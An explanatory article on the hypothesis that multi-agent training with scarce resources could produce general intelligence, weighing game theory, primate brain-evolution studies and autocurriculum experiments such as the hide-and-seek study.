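# Multi-agent environments with limited resources as a route to general intelligence

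## The argument and the ideas it rests on

Multi-agent training builds artificial intelligence by having many learning programs, called agents, learn at the same time in a shared world. Some researchers expect that if this world is short of something the agents need, the agents will have to compete, cooperate, communicate and anticipate one another. They suggest that learning to do this could give the agents general intelligence, the ability to do well across a wide range of tasks, including tasks they never met in training. The idea draws on evolutionary biology, game theory and machine learning. Nobody has yet produced a generally intelligent system this way.

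In *Multi-agent safety* (2020), the AI researcher Richard Ngo gave the simple example of agents in a virtual environment that compete for virtual food because they are rewarded for gathering it. To gather more, they might work out theories of the simulated physics, invent new ways of communicating, or form coalitions. None of this earns reward directly, but an agent that can tell which bush a rival is heading for avoids a wasted trip, and two agents that can signal to each other may hold a patch that neither could hold alone. The food has no value to the experimenters, but Ngo expected them to reward something like it anyway, because counting food is much easier than recognising and rewarding a good theory or a useful alliance.

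Getting from food to general intelligence takes five premises:

1. Where resources are scarce, each agent's reward depends on what the other agents do.
2. An agent's best action therefore depends on what the others will do.
3. The others are learning too, so the problem each agent faces keeps changing.
4. Doing well at a problem that changes in this way takes abilities that are useful elsewhere, such as forecasting, communicating and judging whom to trust.
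5. Training in such a world therefore builds general ability.

Both uses of "therefore" are open to doubt, and a few definitions help to show why.

### Agents, rewards and games

An agent is any system that observes its surroundings and chooses actions. Its policy is the rule, usually a neural network, that turns observations into actions. As the agent acts, the environment returns a reward, a number that indicates how good the agent's situation is. Reinforcement learning is training that makes actions followed by higher reward more likely. The designers decide what earns reward, and the agent has to find out how to get it.

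Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, illustrate the set-up with a game. In each round, the agent guesses how many of two tossed 50-cent coins will land heads, and it keeps both coins if it is right. With fair coins, the best policy is to guess "one" every time, which wins half the rounds. An agent that has found this policy has nothing left to learn, because its guesses do not affect the coins.

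Suppose instead that a second agent lays the coins by hand, out of sight, and pays the dollar itself whenever the guess is right. This is a zero-sum game, in which one side's gain is the other's loss. Guessing "one" every time now fails as soon as the coin-layer adapts. The guesser must then change its policy, the coin-layer responds, and each improvement by one side creates a new problem for the other. A designer could train both sides by self-play, in which a learner practises against current or earlier copies of itself, so its opponents improve as it does.

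The two sides may eventually reach an equilibrium, where no agent can gain by changing only its own policy. In the coin game, each side then picks among its three options at random with equal probability, and the guesser wins a third of the rounds. A learning opponent can therefore produce a long run of new problems that leads only to random choice, because how much there is to learn depends on the game as well as on the opponent.

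Gathering food is rarely zero-sum, because two agents may both eat if they share a bush and both go hungry if they fight over it. Game theorists call a game mixed-motive when the players' interests partly agree and partly conflict.

### The prisoner's dilemma

The best-known mixed-motive game is the prisoner's dilemma. Two agents simultaneously choose whether to cooperate or defect. For a pair of foragers, cooperating might mean leaving some fruit on the bush so that it regrows, and defecting might mean taking all the fruit. The table gives the payoffs to one agent; the other faces the same table.

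| | The other cooperates | The other defects |
|---|---|---|
| **The agent cooperates** | R = 3 (reward for mutual cooperation) | S = 0 (the "sucker's" payoff) |
| **The agent defects** | T = 5 (temptation to defect) | P = 1 (punishment for mutual defection) |

Whatever the other agent does, an agent gets more by defecting (5 instead of 3 if the other cooperates, 1 instead of 0 if it defects). Mutual defection is therefore the only equilibrium, and it gives each agent 1 when both could have had 3 by cooperating. This makes the game a social dilemma, a situation in which each agent gains by acting selfishly but all do worse if all do so. Game theorists usually also require that 2R exceed T + S, which holds here (6 against 5). Otherwise, two agents could do at least as well by taking turns exploiting each other as by always cooperating.

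The game also shows that premise 2 does not follow from premise 1. Each agent's reward depends heavily on the other's choice, since a cooperator gets 3 if the other cooperates and 0 if it defects, but its best action is the same either way. If the other cooperates with probability *p*, cooperating earns 3*p* on average and defecting earns 5*p* + (1 − *p*), or 1 + 4*p*. Defecting therefore earns 1 + *p* more for every value of *p*. An agent could play this game perfectly without predicting its partner's choice, so it has no reason to learn to forecast.

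Suppose the same two agents play ten rounds, and the partner cooperates in the first round and then copies the agent's previous move. Defecting in every round earns the agent 5 + 9 × 1 = 14. Cooperating in every round earns 30, and cooperating nine times and then defecting in the last round earns 32, the most possible. If the partner instead defects every time, always cooperating earns nothing and always defecting earns 10. In the repeated game, the best policy therefore depends on which kind of partner the agent has met, which it can learn only by watching how the partner behaves.

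Scarcity alone may not be enough to make forecasting worthwhile. In this example, the agents also have to meet more than once, remember what happened, and have partners that respond to how they act. A world with little food and none of these features may produce agents that simply grab food.

### What "general" means

Legg and Hutter define intelligence as "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". They collected informal definitions from psychologists and others, extracted what these had in common, and turned the result into a formula for the intelligence Υ of an agent with policy π:

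Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

The sum runs over every environment μ that a computer could in principle simulate and whose total reward never exceeds 1. V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect in that environment. K(μ) is the length, in bits, of the shortest program that describes the environment. Each extra bit halves an environment's weight, so success in any one complicated environment adds very little to the sum. No program can compute K exactly, so the formula is an ideal, and any practical test has to sample from a limited set of tasks.

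IBM's chess computer Deep Blue played chess superbly but could do nothing else. On this measure, Legg and Hutter rank it below a crude learner that only keeps a table of which actions have led to reward, because the crude learner will pick up some regularity in almost any environment. They add that if the rules of chess changed, the champion Garry Kasparov would still be a formidable player, whereas Deep Blue would be useless until engineers had reworked it. *On the universal definition of intelligence* (2026) still discusses Legg and Hutter's definition as one of the main attempts to define intelligence across all kinds of system.

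By this standard, a world where agents compete for limited food is just one of infinitely many environments. A population could become very good at gathering food there and still score about as badly as Deep Blue. High reward in the training environment is therefore not enough to establish premise 5, and neither is behaviour that looks clever to a human observer.

### What evidence would test each premise

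Premise 1, that scarcity makes each agent's reward depend on what the others do, is the easiest to check. An experimenter can hold one agent's policy fixed, replace its neighbours with agents that behave differently, and measure how much its reward changes, first with plenty of food and then with little. If the change is no larger when food is scarce, scarcity does not make the agents' rewards more interdependent in that environment.

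To test premise 2, the experimenter trains an agent from scratch among each of several different groups of neighbours with fixed policies. If the same policy is best in every group, as defection would be in a single round of the prisoner's dilemma, the agent gains nothing by predicting what its neighbours will do.

Testing premise 3 requires comparing agents whose neighbours keep learning with agents whose neighbours have frozen policies. If learning neighbours supply fresh problems, an agent among frozen ones should stop improving sooner. The experimenter should also test late versions of the agents against early ones, since policies can keep changing without getting better. A changing problem may also be harder to learn from. For example, if an agent learns to avoid a rival's favourite bush and the rival then moves on, what the agent learned is no longer true. *Dealing with Non-Stationarity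 in Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Papoudakis, Christianos and colleagues, 2019) surveys methods for coping with the extra difficulties that arise when other agents' policies keep shifting.

Premise 4 is harder to test because it combines two claims, that agents need a certain ability to do well and that the ability is useful elsewhere. Experimenters can test the first claim by taking the ability away. They can block the agents' signals, hide the others' past moves or shrink the agents' memory, and see whether reward falls. If it does not, the agents were using a simpler method. Even if reward falls, the ability may still be a narrow one, such as predicting where these particular rivals will go next.

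*Align to flourish* (2025), from the research laboratory Softmax, states that agents trying to learn their roles from one another need "a very general learning process". The training algorithm could be general in this sense without producing agents that are general learners themselves. Reinforcement learning might keep rewriting a narrow policy to suit each new set of rivals, while the policy could not adapt without further training. An experimenter can test for this by stopping the training, placing the agent among agents it has not encountered, and checking whether it adjusts to them with its policy fixed.

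Testing premise 5 requires measuring transfer, meaning better performance on tasks other than those trained on. Ngo expected that agents with the right cognitive skills should need relatively little further training to perform well on economically valuable tasks. An experimenter could measure how much extra training an agent needs to reach a given standard on a new task. The result would mean little without a control group of agents with the same kind of network and the same amount of training, raised alone or among neighbours that never learn. Otherwise, any benefit might come from a richly detailed world or from the amount of practice. Ngo acknowledged that the challenges of a complex environment could play the same role for a single agent that other agents play in his example.

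### Training in a population and using a team

People also use "multi-agent" to describe teams of models that have already been trained. One model might plan a piece of work, several others carry it out, and another check the results. The team may get more done than any member could alone, but the work need not make any member more capable. In multi-agent training, each agent's policy changes through its experience with the others, and the aim is to produce a more capable individual agent. The five premises concern only this kind of training.

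Much recent writing on groups of AI agents is about their use. *When AIs Become Unruly Swarms* (Bariach and Law, 2026) considers how safety changes as AI agents begin to collaborate. *1,000 AI Agents Started Agreeing Without Anyone Telling Them To* (Öz, 2026) describes agents that each chose between two meaningless options and came to agree, although agreeing earned them no reward. A result like that may reveal a good deal about how groups of models behave, but it is not evidence that being in a group makes a model more intelligent.

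Some projects do both. Softmax, for example, now runs leagues of multiplayer games in which people enter their own coding agents. Entrants can adjust an agent's prompts or memory, which leaves the model itself unchanged, or train a model of their own in the arena. Softmax also advertises that the cooperation and negotiation these agents learn will "carry into the real world", as premise 5 claims.

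### Who has advanced the argument

Softmax is the laboratory most openly committed to the approach. Emmett Shear, a former chief executive of the streaming site Twitch, and the engineer David Bloomin founded it in 2025, according to Deep Tech Week's profile *Softmax*. In a talk summary for the Foresight Institute, Bloomin described training that shifts the focus of learning from the simulated environment to "the minds of other agents", which he believes may lead to general intelligence. Metta AI, an open-source project with ties to Softmax, applies the idea in a simple grid world where agents harvest, share and steal resources.

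Researchers at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, had developed much of the theory by then. DeepMind's *Understanding Agent Cooperation* reported simulations in which self-interested learners became more or less cooperative depending on their environment and cognitive capacity. In *Autocurricula and the Emergence of Innovation from Social Interaction*, Leibo, Hughes and colleagues (2019) argued that agents that learn together can generate their own sequence of lessons. In *A social path to human-like artificial intelligence*, Duéñez-Guzmán, Sadedin and colleagues (2024) restated the case in terms of data, arguing that other agents can supply new experience to a learner that would otherwise run out of it.

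The idea that social life demands intelligence predates these simulations and began as a claim about animals. The psychologist Nicholas Humphrey proposed in *The social function of intellect* (1976) that apes and humans owe their creative intelligence mainly to the difficulty of living with others of their own species.

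## Whether social life made primates intelligent

The primatologist Alison Jolly, who studied ring-tailed lemurs in Madagascar, made a similar argument before Humphrey in a 1966 paper in *Science*, as Olena recounts in *Esteemed Primatologist Dies*. Lemurs live in troops much as monkeys do but are far less skilful with objects, so Jolly inferred that primate society came before primate intelligence and helped to produce it. Humphrey acknowledged in a postscript that her paper had anticipated several of his points.

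Humphrey wanted to explain why apes can solve difficult problems in the laboratory when he had never heard of a wild chimpanzee using its full powers of reasoning on a practical problem. He watched gorillas in the Virunga mountains for two months and saw them do little except eat, sleep and play, because their food was abundant and easy to harvest. Chimpanzees do use tools, such as probes for fishing termites out of a mound, but they learn to use them by trial and error or by copying an older animal. If natural selection removes abilities that animals do not need, apes must have needed their intelligence for something other than getting food.

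Humphrey traced primate intelligence to the politics of group life. Living in a group lets the young stay dependent for years and learn from experienced adults, but it also makes animals compete for the same food and mates. Each does best by outmanoeuvring the others without destroying the group it depends on. Humphrey compared this to chess, where a player has to look ahead through a branching tree of moves and replies. Because the rivals all belong to one breeding population, any heritable gain in cunning spreads and raises the standard for the next generation. He called this a ratchet, and expected it to stop when social disputes took up too much time, since animals have to make up for time spent socialising by being more productive in the rest of the day.

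In this account, squabbles over scarce food and mates create the political problems, but hungry animals have less time for politics. Humphrey cited Richard Wrangham's observation that the chimpanzees at Gombe, in Tanzania, became much less sociable in a year of poor harvest.

Humphrey also believed that people apply social intelligence outside social life. They treat things like partners in a conversation, which is a mistake in roulette but can work in gardening, because plants and gardener respond to each other. He speculated that agriculture and chemistry began as lucky misapplications of social thinking. This claim about transfer resembles premise 5, and Humphrey wanted it tested. In the test, the subject would face conditions that kept changing, partly because of its own behaviour, perhaps with a computer-controlled "social robot" as its partner. He predicted that this test of social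 skill would also measure high-level intelligence.

The closest thing to such a test in lemurs, the animals Jolly studied, gives little support to the wider claim, because it linked group living to a particular social skill but not to a general one. *Social animals have more social smarts* (2013) reports an experiment at Duke University in which lemurs of six species could take food from a plate that a person was watching or from one that nobody was watching. Species that live in larger groups were more likely to steal behind the person's back. But they did no better on a nonsocial test of self-control, and brain size predicted neither result.

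### Group size and the neocortex

In 1988 the psychologists Richard Byrne and Andrew Whiten gathered the arguments that social life made primates intelligent in *Machiavellian Intelligence*. *Machiavellian strategist or cultural learner?* summarises their hypothesis as the claim that large brains evolved because strategic thinking helps an animal manage its relationships. On this view, successful individuals keep track of information about others, including third parties, and use it to their advantage.

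The anthropologist Robin Dunbar turned this into a prediction about anatomy. If a brain has to keep track of relationships, species with larger groups should have more of the tissue that does the work. In 1992 he compared 38 genera of primates on two measures. One was average group size. The other was the neocortex ratio, the volume of the neocortex (the outer part of the brain, which is involved in memory, learning and processing information) divided by the volume of the rest of the brain. The best-known version of his result is the line

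log₁₀(group size) = 0.093 + 3.389 × log₁₀(neocortex ratio)

which accounts for about 76% of the variation in group size on this scale. A doubling of the ratio goes with roughly ten times as many companions. The human ratio is about 4.1, which gives a group of about 148, the origin of the popular figure of 150 known as Dunbar's number. The share of fruit in a species' diet showed no such relation to its neocortex ratio.

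This strong correlation persuaded many people of what Dunbar called the social brain hypothesis. But it does not establish which came first, because large brains might have made large groups possible rather than evolved to cope with them. Group size is also a crude measure of social difficulty. Living among a hundred animals that graze side by side may be less demanding than living among five that form and break alliances.

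### A simulated arms race

Simulation is another way to examine Humphrey's ratchet. In *The dynamics of Machiavellian intelligence*, Gavrilets and Vose (2006) simulated populations of 50 to 150 individuals in which males compete for mates using strategies that they invent or learn from one another. Genes control a male's learning ability, which determines how easily he picks up a strategy, and his cerebral capacity, which determines how many he can hold. Each strategy has a fixed value in contests, and the more valuable ones tend to be harder to learn.

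A male's strength *m* is the total value of the strategies he knows. The probability that male *i* beats male *j* is

p = e^(γ(mᵢ − mⱼ)) / (1 + e^(γ(mᵢ − mⱼ)))

where γ sets how much a given advantage counts. Only the difference in strength matters, so any strategy that both males know cancels out. A male gains by knowing something that his rival does not, and that advantage disappears as the strategy spreads. Males who win more contests father more offspring. Against this, any increase in learning ability or capacity lowers an individual's chance of surviving to adulthood.

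Both traits started at zero in every population and stayed close to zero for thousands of generations. Learning ability is useless without capacity, and both are useless without somebody to learn from, so a mutation in one trait alone only makes its carrier more likely to die. With realistic settings, the two traits took between 5,000 and 25,000 generations to occur together and last long enough to benefit their carriers. Both then rose rapidly, in what Gavrilets and Vose call a cognitive explosion, and levelled off about 5,000 to 10,000 generations later.

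They attribute the levelling off to the disadvantages of large brains. That fits learning ability, which settled at an intermediate value where a further increase would have reduced survival too much to be worth the gain in mating. But capacity kept rising towards the program's maximum. In one set of runs with a maximum of 64 strategies, average capacity reached 54.5. Under the model's survival formula, a brain of that kind kills about one young individual in ten, which is hardly enough to prevent further growth. Raising the maximum produced larger capacities, partly because the formula bases the survival penalty on capacity as a fraction of the maximum, so a higher maximum reduces the penalty for each additional strategy. The simulation therefore supports the idea that an arms race can escalate, but gives little evidence of where a real one would stop.

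It is also a rather odd kind of intelligence. The strategies became simpler over time because easy ones spread faster than hard ones, so the males ended up knowing many fairly simple ones. No male predicts what his rival will do, whereas memory helped the evolved networks in *Cooperation and the evolution of intelligence* to recognise an opponent's strategy. Gavrilets and Vose mention that a brain built for social contests could later serve technology or language, but their simulated males only compete for mates.

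### Fruit, leaves and mating systems

Dunbar's correlation has not held up well in larger samples. In *Investigating the evolutionary drivers of primate brain size* (2017), DeCasien describes two studies that contradicted each other. One found that monogamous primates had the largest brains, while the other found that species in which several males and females live and mate together did. Both were presented as support for the social brain hypothesis. If the hypothesis can fit both results, it needs a much firmer definition of social complexity.

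DeCasien, James Higham and Scott Williams then assembled data on 144 species. They allowed for shared ancestry, since two closely related species may both have large brains because their common ancestor did. Once they also allowed for body size, diet explained differences in brain size, but group size and mating system did not. Fruit-eaters had larger brains than leaf-eaters. Dunbar had studied the neocortex rather than the whole brain, so the comparison with his work is not exact, but the result was strong evidence against the idea that group size drives brain growth in general.

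The effect of fruit has two possible explanations. Fruit ripens in scattered places at particular times and often has a tough skin, so finding and opening it may take more thought than eating leaves. Fruit is also richer food than leaves, so it may simply supply the energy for a larger brain. Only the first explanation involves a difficult task selecting for intelligence.

Grabowski, Kopperud and colleagues (2022) found evidence for both explanations in *Both Diet and Sociality Affect Primate Brain-Size Evolution*. They analysed 128 species with a method that lets brain size adapt gradually, so a species that recently changed its diet may not yet have the brain size that diet favours. Their best model combined diet, mating system and group size, and explained 31% of the variation in brain size that body size did not explain. Its estimates imply that a lineage that lived in groups of several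 males and females for the whole 73 million years of the family tree would end up with about three times the relative brain size of one in which males ranged over the territories of separate females for the same period. Leaf-eating was associated with smaller brains, though the estimated effect was not much larger than its standard error. Doubling group size was associated with a brain 2.7% smaller. If social life did enlarge primate brains, the kind of relationships seems to have mattered more than the size of the group.

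The disagreement continues partly because researchers measure different things. *Socioecological complexity in primate groups and its cognitive correlates* found 44 studies of primate brain size, which used different brain measures, behaviours and samples of species. The answer may also differ between parts of the brain. In *Linking the evolution of two prefrontal brain regions*, the distance a species travels each day, a rough measure of how hard it is to find food, predicted the size of the whole brain better than population density did. For one region at the very front of the brain, the two mattered about equally.

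### Making the brain earn its energy

According to Grabowski and colleagues, the human brain uses about 20% of the body's resting energy in adults and about 66% at its peak in childhood. *Inference of ecological and social drivers of human brain-size evolution* (González-Forero and Gardner, 2018) describes a model in which individuals must use skills stored in the brain to obtain this energy. A simulated female divides her energy between her brain, her reproductive tissue and the rest of her body. A larger brain lets her learn and remember more skills, which she uses to extract more energy by solving four kinds of problem. Selection acts on how she divides her energy as she grows.

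González-Forero and Gardner tried every mix of the four problems for which they could solve the model, and looked for the one that produced adult brain and body sizes closest to those of modern humans.

| Type of problem | Share in the best-fitting mix | Effect on brain size of adding more |
|---|---|---|
| One individual against nature | 60% | Larger |
| Two partners against nature | 30% | Smaller |
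| One pair against another pair | 10% | Usually smaller |
| One individual against another | About 0% | Larger or smaller, depending on how quickly extra skill stops paying |

The percentages describe the problems that the simulated females face, not how much each problem contributed to human intelligence. Cooperation made up 30% of the problems but made brains smaller, because each female could rely on her partner's skill instead of growing a larger brain herself. Competition between individuals could enlarge the brain, but it left the body too small to be human. When competition was more frequent, the arms race sometimes went round in cycles or collapsed. Clever rivals made energy so hard to win that a large brain was no longer worth growing, and the females did better to stop growing and breed early.

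This is almost the opposite of what Gavrilets and Vose found, and much of the difference comes from what the winners get. In Gavrilets and Vose's model, males win mates, and their brains modestly increase their risk of early death. In González-Forero and Gardner's model, females compete for the energy their brains need, so if two rivals both become cleverer, neither gets more food and both have a larger brain to feed. Ecological problems don't become harder when an animal learns to solve them, so ecological skill is a more dependable use of brain energy in this model. Humphrey, by contrast, had argued that intelligence increases because rivals keep becoming harder to beat.

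McElreath (2018), in *Sizing up human brain evolution*, praised the method but pointed out that some of the model's predictions are sensitive to details, that it leaves out the workings of culture, and that it covers only humans. The close match to human brain size is also less impressive than it looks. González-Forero and Gómez-Robles (2025), in *Why did the human brain size evolve?*, list 26 parameters, of which 12 came from measurements. The modellers adjusted several others by hand so that the results resembled human growth, and chose the mix of problems because it gave the right adult sizes.

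González-Forero (2024), in *Evolutionary–developmental (evo-devo) dynamics of hominin brain size*, extended the model to follow evolution over time and reproduced the brain and body sizes of seven species of humans and their extinct relatives. In the model, brains grew without direct selection for brain size. Genes that enlarged the brain also tended to increase the number of mature ovarian follicles, which determine fertility in the model, so selection for follicles enlarged the brain too. This link arose when individuals faced a challenging ecology and could keep benefiting from new skills, as they might when learning from a growing culture.

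On this account the human brain is a useful by-product. González-Forero and Gómez-Robles acknowledge how much the result depends on the way the model is built. It holds survival constant and makes fertility depend directly only on follicles, so selection cannot act directly on the brain. They also compared the simulated histories with fossils and found some poor fits. For example, Neanderthal-sized brains appear too early, and the brain of *Homo habilis* swings between 400 and almost 1,000 grams before settling.

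### Culture as a third explanation

The evidence for both the social and ecological accounts may reflect the effects of learning from others. *The Cultural Brain Hypothesis* (Muthukrishna, Doebeli and colleagues, 2018) models the idea that brains evolved to store and manage knowledge, whether an animal works it out alone or learns it from others. A large group holds more knowledge worth learning, so its members benefit more from larger brains, and useful knowledge about food can in turn support a larger group. Brain size and group size would then rise together even if animals never outwitted one another.

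According to *Runaway brain‐culture coevolution as a reason for larger brains*, almost any skill could drive the process if it is mentally demanding, has to be copied accurately and helps its owner to reproduce. The strategies in Gavrilets and Vose's simulation qualify, and so would a better way of cracking nuts. In González-Forero and Gardner's model, brains reached human size only when extra skill continued to bring large benefits. The hypothesis suggests that this could happen because a child with a rich culture to learn from does not run out of useful things to learn.

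Humphrey noticed, however, that an animal that can copy a technique does not need the intelligence to invent it. He suspected that the tool-using chimpanzees of Gombe might have less need to be inventive as individuals than the nearby baboons. Copying can reward better learners, but it can also let mediocre ones get by, and the same could be true of artificial agents that copy one another.

### Sociable animals that are not especially clever

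If living in groups were enough to produce intelligence, few social animals would be dull and few solitary ones clever. Humphrey himself worried about wolves, which he thought had complex societies but not the intelligence to match, and about orang-utans, which are highly intelligent but much less social. He admitted that such cases were easy to explain away, because nobody had agreed on how to measure social complexity or intelligence.

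Later papers have added cases that don't fit the social brain hypothesis. González-Forero and Gardner cite naked mole rats, the most specialised cooperative breeders among the mole rats, which have the smallest brains for their size. *Multiple Determinants of Whole and Regional Brain Volume among Terrestrial Carnivorans* notes that bears and the weasel family are largely asocial but have relatively large brains. Sociality did not explain overall brain size among these carnivores, although the more social species had a relatively larger cerebrum. Hardie and Cooney (2022), in *Sociality, ecology and developmental constraints predict variation in brain size across birds*, compared 1,886 bird species and found that social bonds and territoriality were related to brain size, but in the opposite direction to the one the hypothesis predicts.

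Recent results are mixed. *Ecological not social factors explain brain size in cephalopods* reports evidence against the social hypothesis in octopuses, squid and their relatives. *Social fish have larger brains and greater relative telencephalon sizes* supports the hypothesis by comparing wild fish of the same species, which avoids many of the differences that complicate comparisons between species. *Tolerant and despotic macaques show divergent temperament but similar theory of mind* studied behaviour and found less of an effect. Monkeys from very different kinds of society were about equally good at theory of mind, the ability to model others by attributing beliefs and goals to them.

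These exceptions weaken the general claim that social life produces intelligence more than they weaken Humphrey's argument, which was about societies in which animals gain by anticipating one another. A large society may require very little thought if each member has a fixed job, or has one best move whatever its neighbours do, as in a single round of the prisoner's dilemma. But if Humphrey's argument is defended this way, group size is the wrong thing to measure, and the most famous evidence for the hypothesis is based on group size.

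### One lineage and an expensive organ

Human-level intelligence has evolved once, as far as anyone knows. González-Forero and Gómez-Robles point out that this leaves effectively a single data point, and that whatever enlarged the brains of other primates need not have enlarged ours. Our ancestors' diet, social groups, tools and teaching also changed together over millions of years, and nobody can rerun the process with one of them held constant. The biological record makes it plausible that social competition contributed to human intelligence, but does not show that it was the main cause, let alone that it would be enough on its own.

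Most of this evidence concerns brain size and why a larger brain was worth the energy it used. The designer of a neural network usually chooses its size in advance and pays for the electricity, so the food that artificial agents collect adds to their score but does not power the network. An arms race between them therefore need not collapse for the reason it did in González-Forero and Gardner's model. But the biological arms race is supposed to have produced mainly a bigger brain, which the designer has already supplied. The other agents still have to provide a reason to use that capacity for something more general than beating the current neighbours. The lemurs are about the most direct animal evidence on whether they would.

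## How learning opponents and partners create a curriculum

A large neural network learns only as much as its tasks require, and in most research people have to build those tasks. Leibo and colleagues call this bottleneck the "problem problem". If intelligence is the ability to cope with many different environments, an agent can keep becoming more intelligent only if people keep adding environments. They compare building these environments to designing video games.

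A one-player version of the board game Go shows how a fixed task limits learning. The player puts black stones on a 19 × 19 grid and tries to surround as much territory as possible. The best solution is to line the edge of the grid with stones, and after finding it the player has nothing left to learn. If a second player takes turns placing white stones, the puzzle becomes Go, which people have studied for thousands of years without exhausting it. All the extra difficulty comes from the opponent, since the board is the same.

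Leibo and colleagues' answer to the problem problem is the automatic curriculum, or autocurriculum. Researchers usually arrange a curriculum by hand, from easy tasks to hard ones. An automatic curriculum arises when agents adapt to one another and so keep changing one another's tasks. Each step is a challenge, which they define as a change in how well a policy does compared with the alternatives. Suppose an agent always walks to the nearest bush, and a rival learns to get there first. The agent's old policy now earns less than a longer walk to another bush, which used to be a waste of time. The agent will try the longer walk because it is pursuing reward, so it does not need to be curious or set time aside for experiments.

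An agent that changes its strategy also has new skills to learn. Guarding a bush, for example, takes a long series of movements, and some of them become useless when a rival learns to approach from behind. Leibo and colleagues expect such disturbances to push learners out of mediocre policies where they would otherwise stay stuck.

### Challenges from rivals and from within the group

Leibo and colleagues call a challenge exogenous when it comes from competition between units at the same level, such as two agents, two ant colonies or two companies. They call it endogenous when it comes from inside a unit, because the smaller units within it compete or fail to coordinate. Cancer is an endogenous challenge to an animal because some of the animal's cells multiply at the expense of the rest.

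For a group of foragers, the endogenous challenge might be that each member takes too much fruit from a shared patch. The group could punish greedy members, but punishing takes time and effort, and each member would rather leave it to somebody else, so the solution creates a second social dilemma. If the group appoints guards, somebody has to make sure that the guards do their job. Leibo and colleagues suggest that solving one social dilemma always creates another, which could supply a group with challenges of growing scope. They reject several models in which the problem disappears because, they argue, these make punishment or monitoring unrealistically easy. However, they list as open questions how to state the principle formally and what experiments could refute it. The case for exogenous challenges is much stronger, because programs have been learning backgammon, chess and Go from their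 own games for decades.

### Why evenly matched opponents teach more

Suppose an agent gets 1 for winning a game and 0 for losing, and wins with probability *p*. Its average reward is *p*. A win differs from this average by 1 − *p* and a loss by *p*, so the variance of the reward is

p(1 − p)² + (1 − p)p² = p(1 − p)

The entropy of the outcome measures how much an observer who already knows *p* learns, on average, from seeing who won.

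| Probability of winning | Variance of the reward | Standard deviation | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 1 bit |
| 0.8 | 0.16 | 0.40 | 0.72 bits |
| 0.99 | 0.0099 | 0.10 | 0.08 bits |

The variance matters because of how policy-gradient methods, a common kind of reinforcement learning, update the network. After each game they make the agent's actions more likely if the result was better than average and less likely if it was worse. The average update is

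E[(R − p) × ∇ log π]

where R is the reward and ∇ log π is the direction in which to change the network's weights to make the chosen actions more likely. This is the covariance between the reward and that direction, and a covariance can never exceed the product of the two standard deviations. Other things being equal, the largest possible average update is therefore about five times smaller against an opponent that the agent beats 99% of the time than against an equal. The same holds for an opponent that beats the agent 99% of the time. Self-play avoids both extremes automatically, since a copy of the agent is exactly as good as the agent.

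This calculation only gives an upper limit, and the actual signal can be zero. At the equilibrium of rock-paper-scissors, as in the coin game, both players choose all options equally often, here a third of the time each. Wins, draws and losses are then equally common, so the outcome is as uncertain as it can be. But against such an opponent, rock, paper and scissors all earn the same on average. Making one of them more likely gains nothing, so the expected policy gradient is zero. Individual games still change the weights, but these changes cancel out on average.

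*A Comparison of Self-Play Algorithms Under a Generalized Framework* (2020) describes a case where self-play could fail to produce learning from the start. Its agents played repeated rounds of rock-paper-scissors, so they could spot and exploit patterns in an opponent's play. But an untrained network probably plays roughly at random, which is already an equilibrium, so self-play may never teach it to exploit an opponent. A 50% win rate can mean that two agents are rapidly improving together or that neither is learning anything.

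### The hide-and-seek experiment

The best-known demonstration of an automatic curriculum is a game of hide-and-seek in a simulated physical world. In *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula*, Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues (2019) put one to three hiders and one to three seekers into an area with random walls and rooms, three to nine movable boxes and two ramps. Agents can move, grab objects and lock them in place, and only the team that locked an object can unlock it. Each agent sees only what is in front of it and not blocked from view.

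A game lasts 240 time steps. During the first 96, the seekers cannot move and nobody earns anything, which gives the hiders time to prepare. At each later step, the hiders get 1 if all of them are out of sight and −1 if a seeker can see any of them. The seekers get the opposite, so the game is zero-sum between the teams, while teammates share the same interests. The only other reward is a penalty of 10 for going too far outside the play area, so agents earn nothing for touching a box or a ramp.

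All the agents used copies of one network with 1.6 million parameters, but each acted on its own observations and memory. They went through six stages as they trained by self-play.

| Stage | What the agents learned | Games played by then |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Running and chasing | Seekers chase, hiders run away | From the start |
| 2. Fort building | Hiders make shelters from boxes and lock them in place | About 25 million |
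| 3. Ramp use | Seekers use ramps to get over the walls | About 100 million |
| 4. Ramp defence | Hiders drag the ramps to the edge of the area and lock them | About 110 million |
| 5. Box surfing | Seekers climb from a locked ramp onto a box and ride it to the shelter | About 380 million |
| 6. Surf defence | Hiders lock all the boxes before building | Later still |

Baker and colleagues had expected ramp defence to be the last stage. They had not anticipated box surfing, which works because the simulation lets an agent push itself along while standing on a box it is holding. Each stage makes sense as a response to the one before. Seekers have no use for a ramp until there is a shelter to climb into, and hiders have no reason to lock the ramps away until seekers use them. This sequence is good evidence for premise 3, that learning neighbours keep changing the problem an agent faces.

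The agents also learned to divide work within a team. Hiders often fetched one box each, and teams of two locked 25% more boxes than a lone hider, while teams of three locked 36% more. Small teams still often ran out of time to lock everything, so the hiders' reward kept falling after they discovered surf defence. Reward is therefore a poor measure of progress in such a game, since a team can become more skilful while its reward falls.

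In a test of how scale affects training, agents needed 132.3 million games, played over 34 hours, to reach ramp defence. When Baker and colleagues cut the experience used for each update to a quarter or less, the agents never reached that stage.

The physical surroundings also mattered. With random walls, all six stages appeared even in one-against-one games with seven boxes of a fixed shape. Without walls, teams of varying size reached four stages, while one-against-one games reached only two, with the hider running away and holding up a box as a shield. The opponents were learning in every version, so the length of the curriculum depended on what else was in the world. Baker and colleagues acknowledge that the possible strategies are limited and that the agents would probably not get past the sixth stage. The problem problem therefore remains in a milder form, because people no longer have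 to design each lesson but still have to build a world with enough lessons in it.

The researchers added food to some variants of hide-and-seek. When hiders could eat only while all of them were hidden, they built their shelters around the food. In another version, each piece disappeared when eaten and a new one appeared somewhere else in a central square. The hiders enclosed the whole square if its sides were a fifth as long as those of the play area, but if they were a quarter as long, the hiders ignored the food and built a small shelter for themselves. In a third game, the seekers had to collect food and the hiders had to stop them. The hiders pushed the seekers into a corner while the seekers were still unable to move and walled them in with boxes, although the researchers had expected a large fort around the food.

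### Hide-and-seek against curiosity

A designer can also get agents to explore without opponents by rewarding curiosity. Baker and colleagues rewarded agents for reaching situations they had rarely encountered. When the program measured novelty only by the boxes' positions, a lone agent moved the boxes a great deal. When the measure also included the boxes' rotation and speed, or everything the hide-and-seek agents could observe, agents moved the boxes much less, because so many more situations counted as new that an agent could find novelty without touching a box. A more advanced curiosity method did only slightly better.

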